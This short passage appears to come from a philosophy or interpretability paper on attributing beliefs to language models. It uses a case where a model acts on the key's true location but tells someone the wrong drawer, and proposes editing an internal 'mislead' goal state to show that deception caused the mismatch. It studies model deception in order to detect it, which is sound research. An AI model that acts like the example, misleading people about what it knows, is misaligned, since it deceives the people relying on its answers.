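A mismatch between tasks doesn't always count against a belief. Suppose the model opens the left drawer to get the key but tells someone else that the key is in the right one. Different states may control its action and its answer, in which case neither is a belief that covers both. Or the model may have one belief and a second goal, to mislead. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs help a model deceive as well as inform, so one can't predict its answer without knowing its goal. Researchers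 could look for the state that encodes the second goal and change it from "mislead" to "inform". If the answer then changes to "left" while the action stays the same, and overwriting B changes both, the original mismatch came from the goal.
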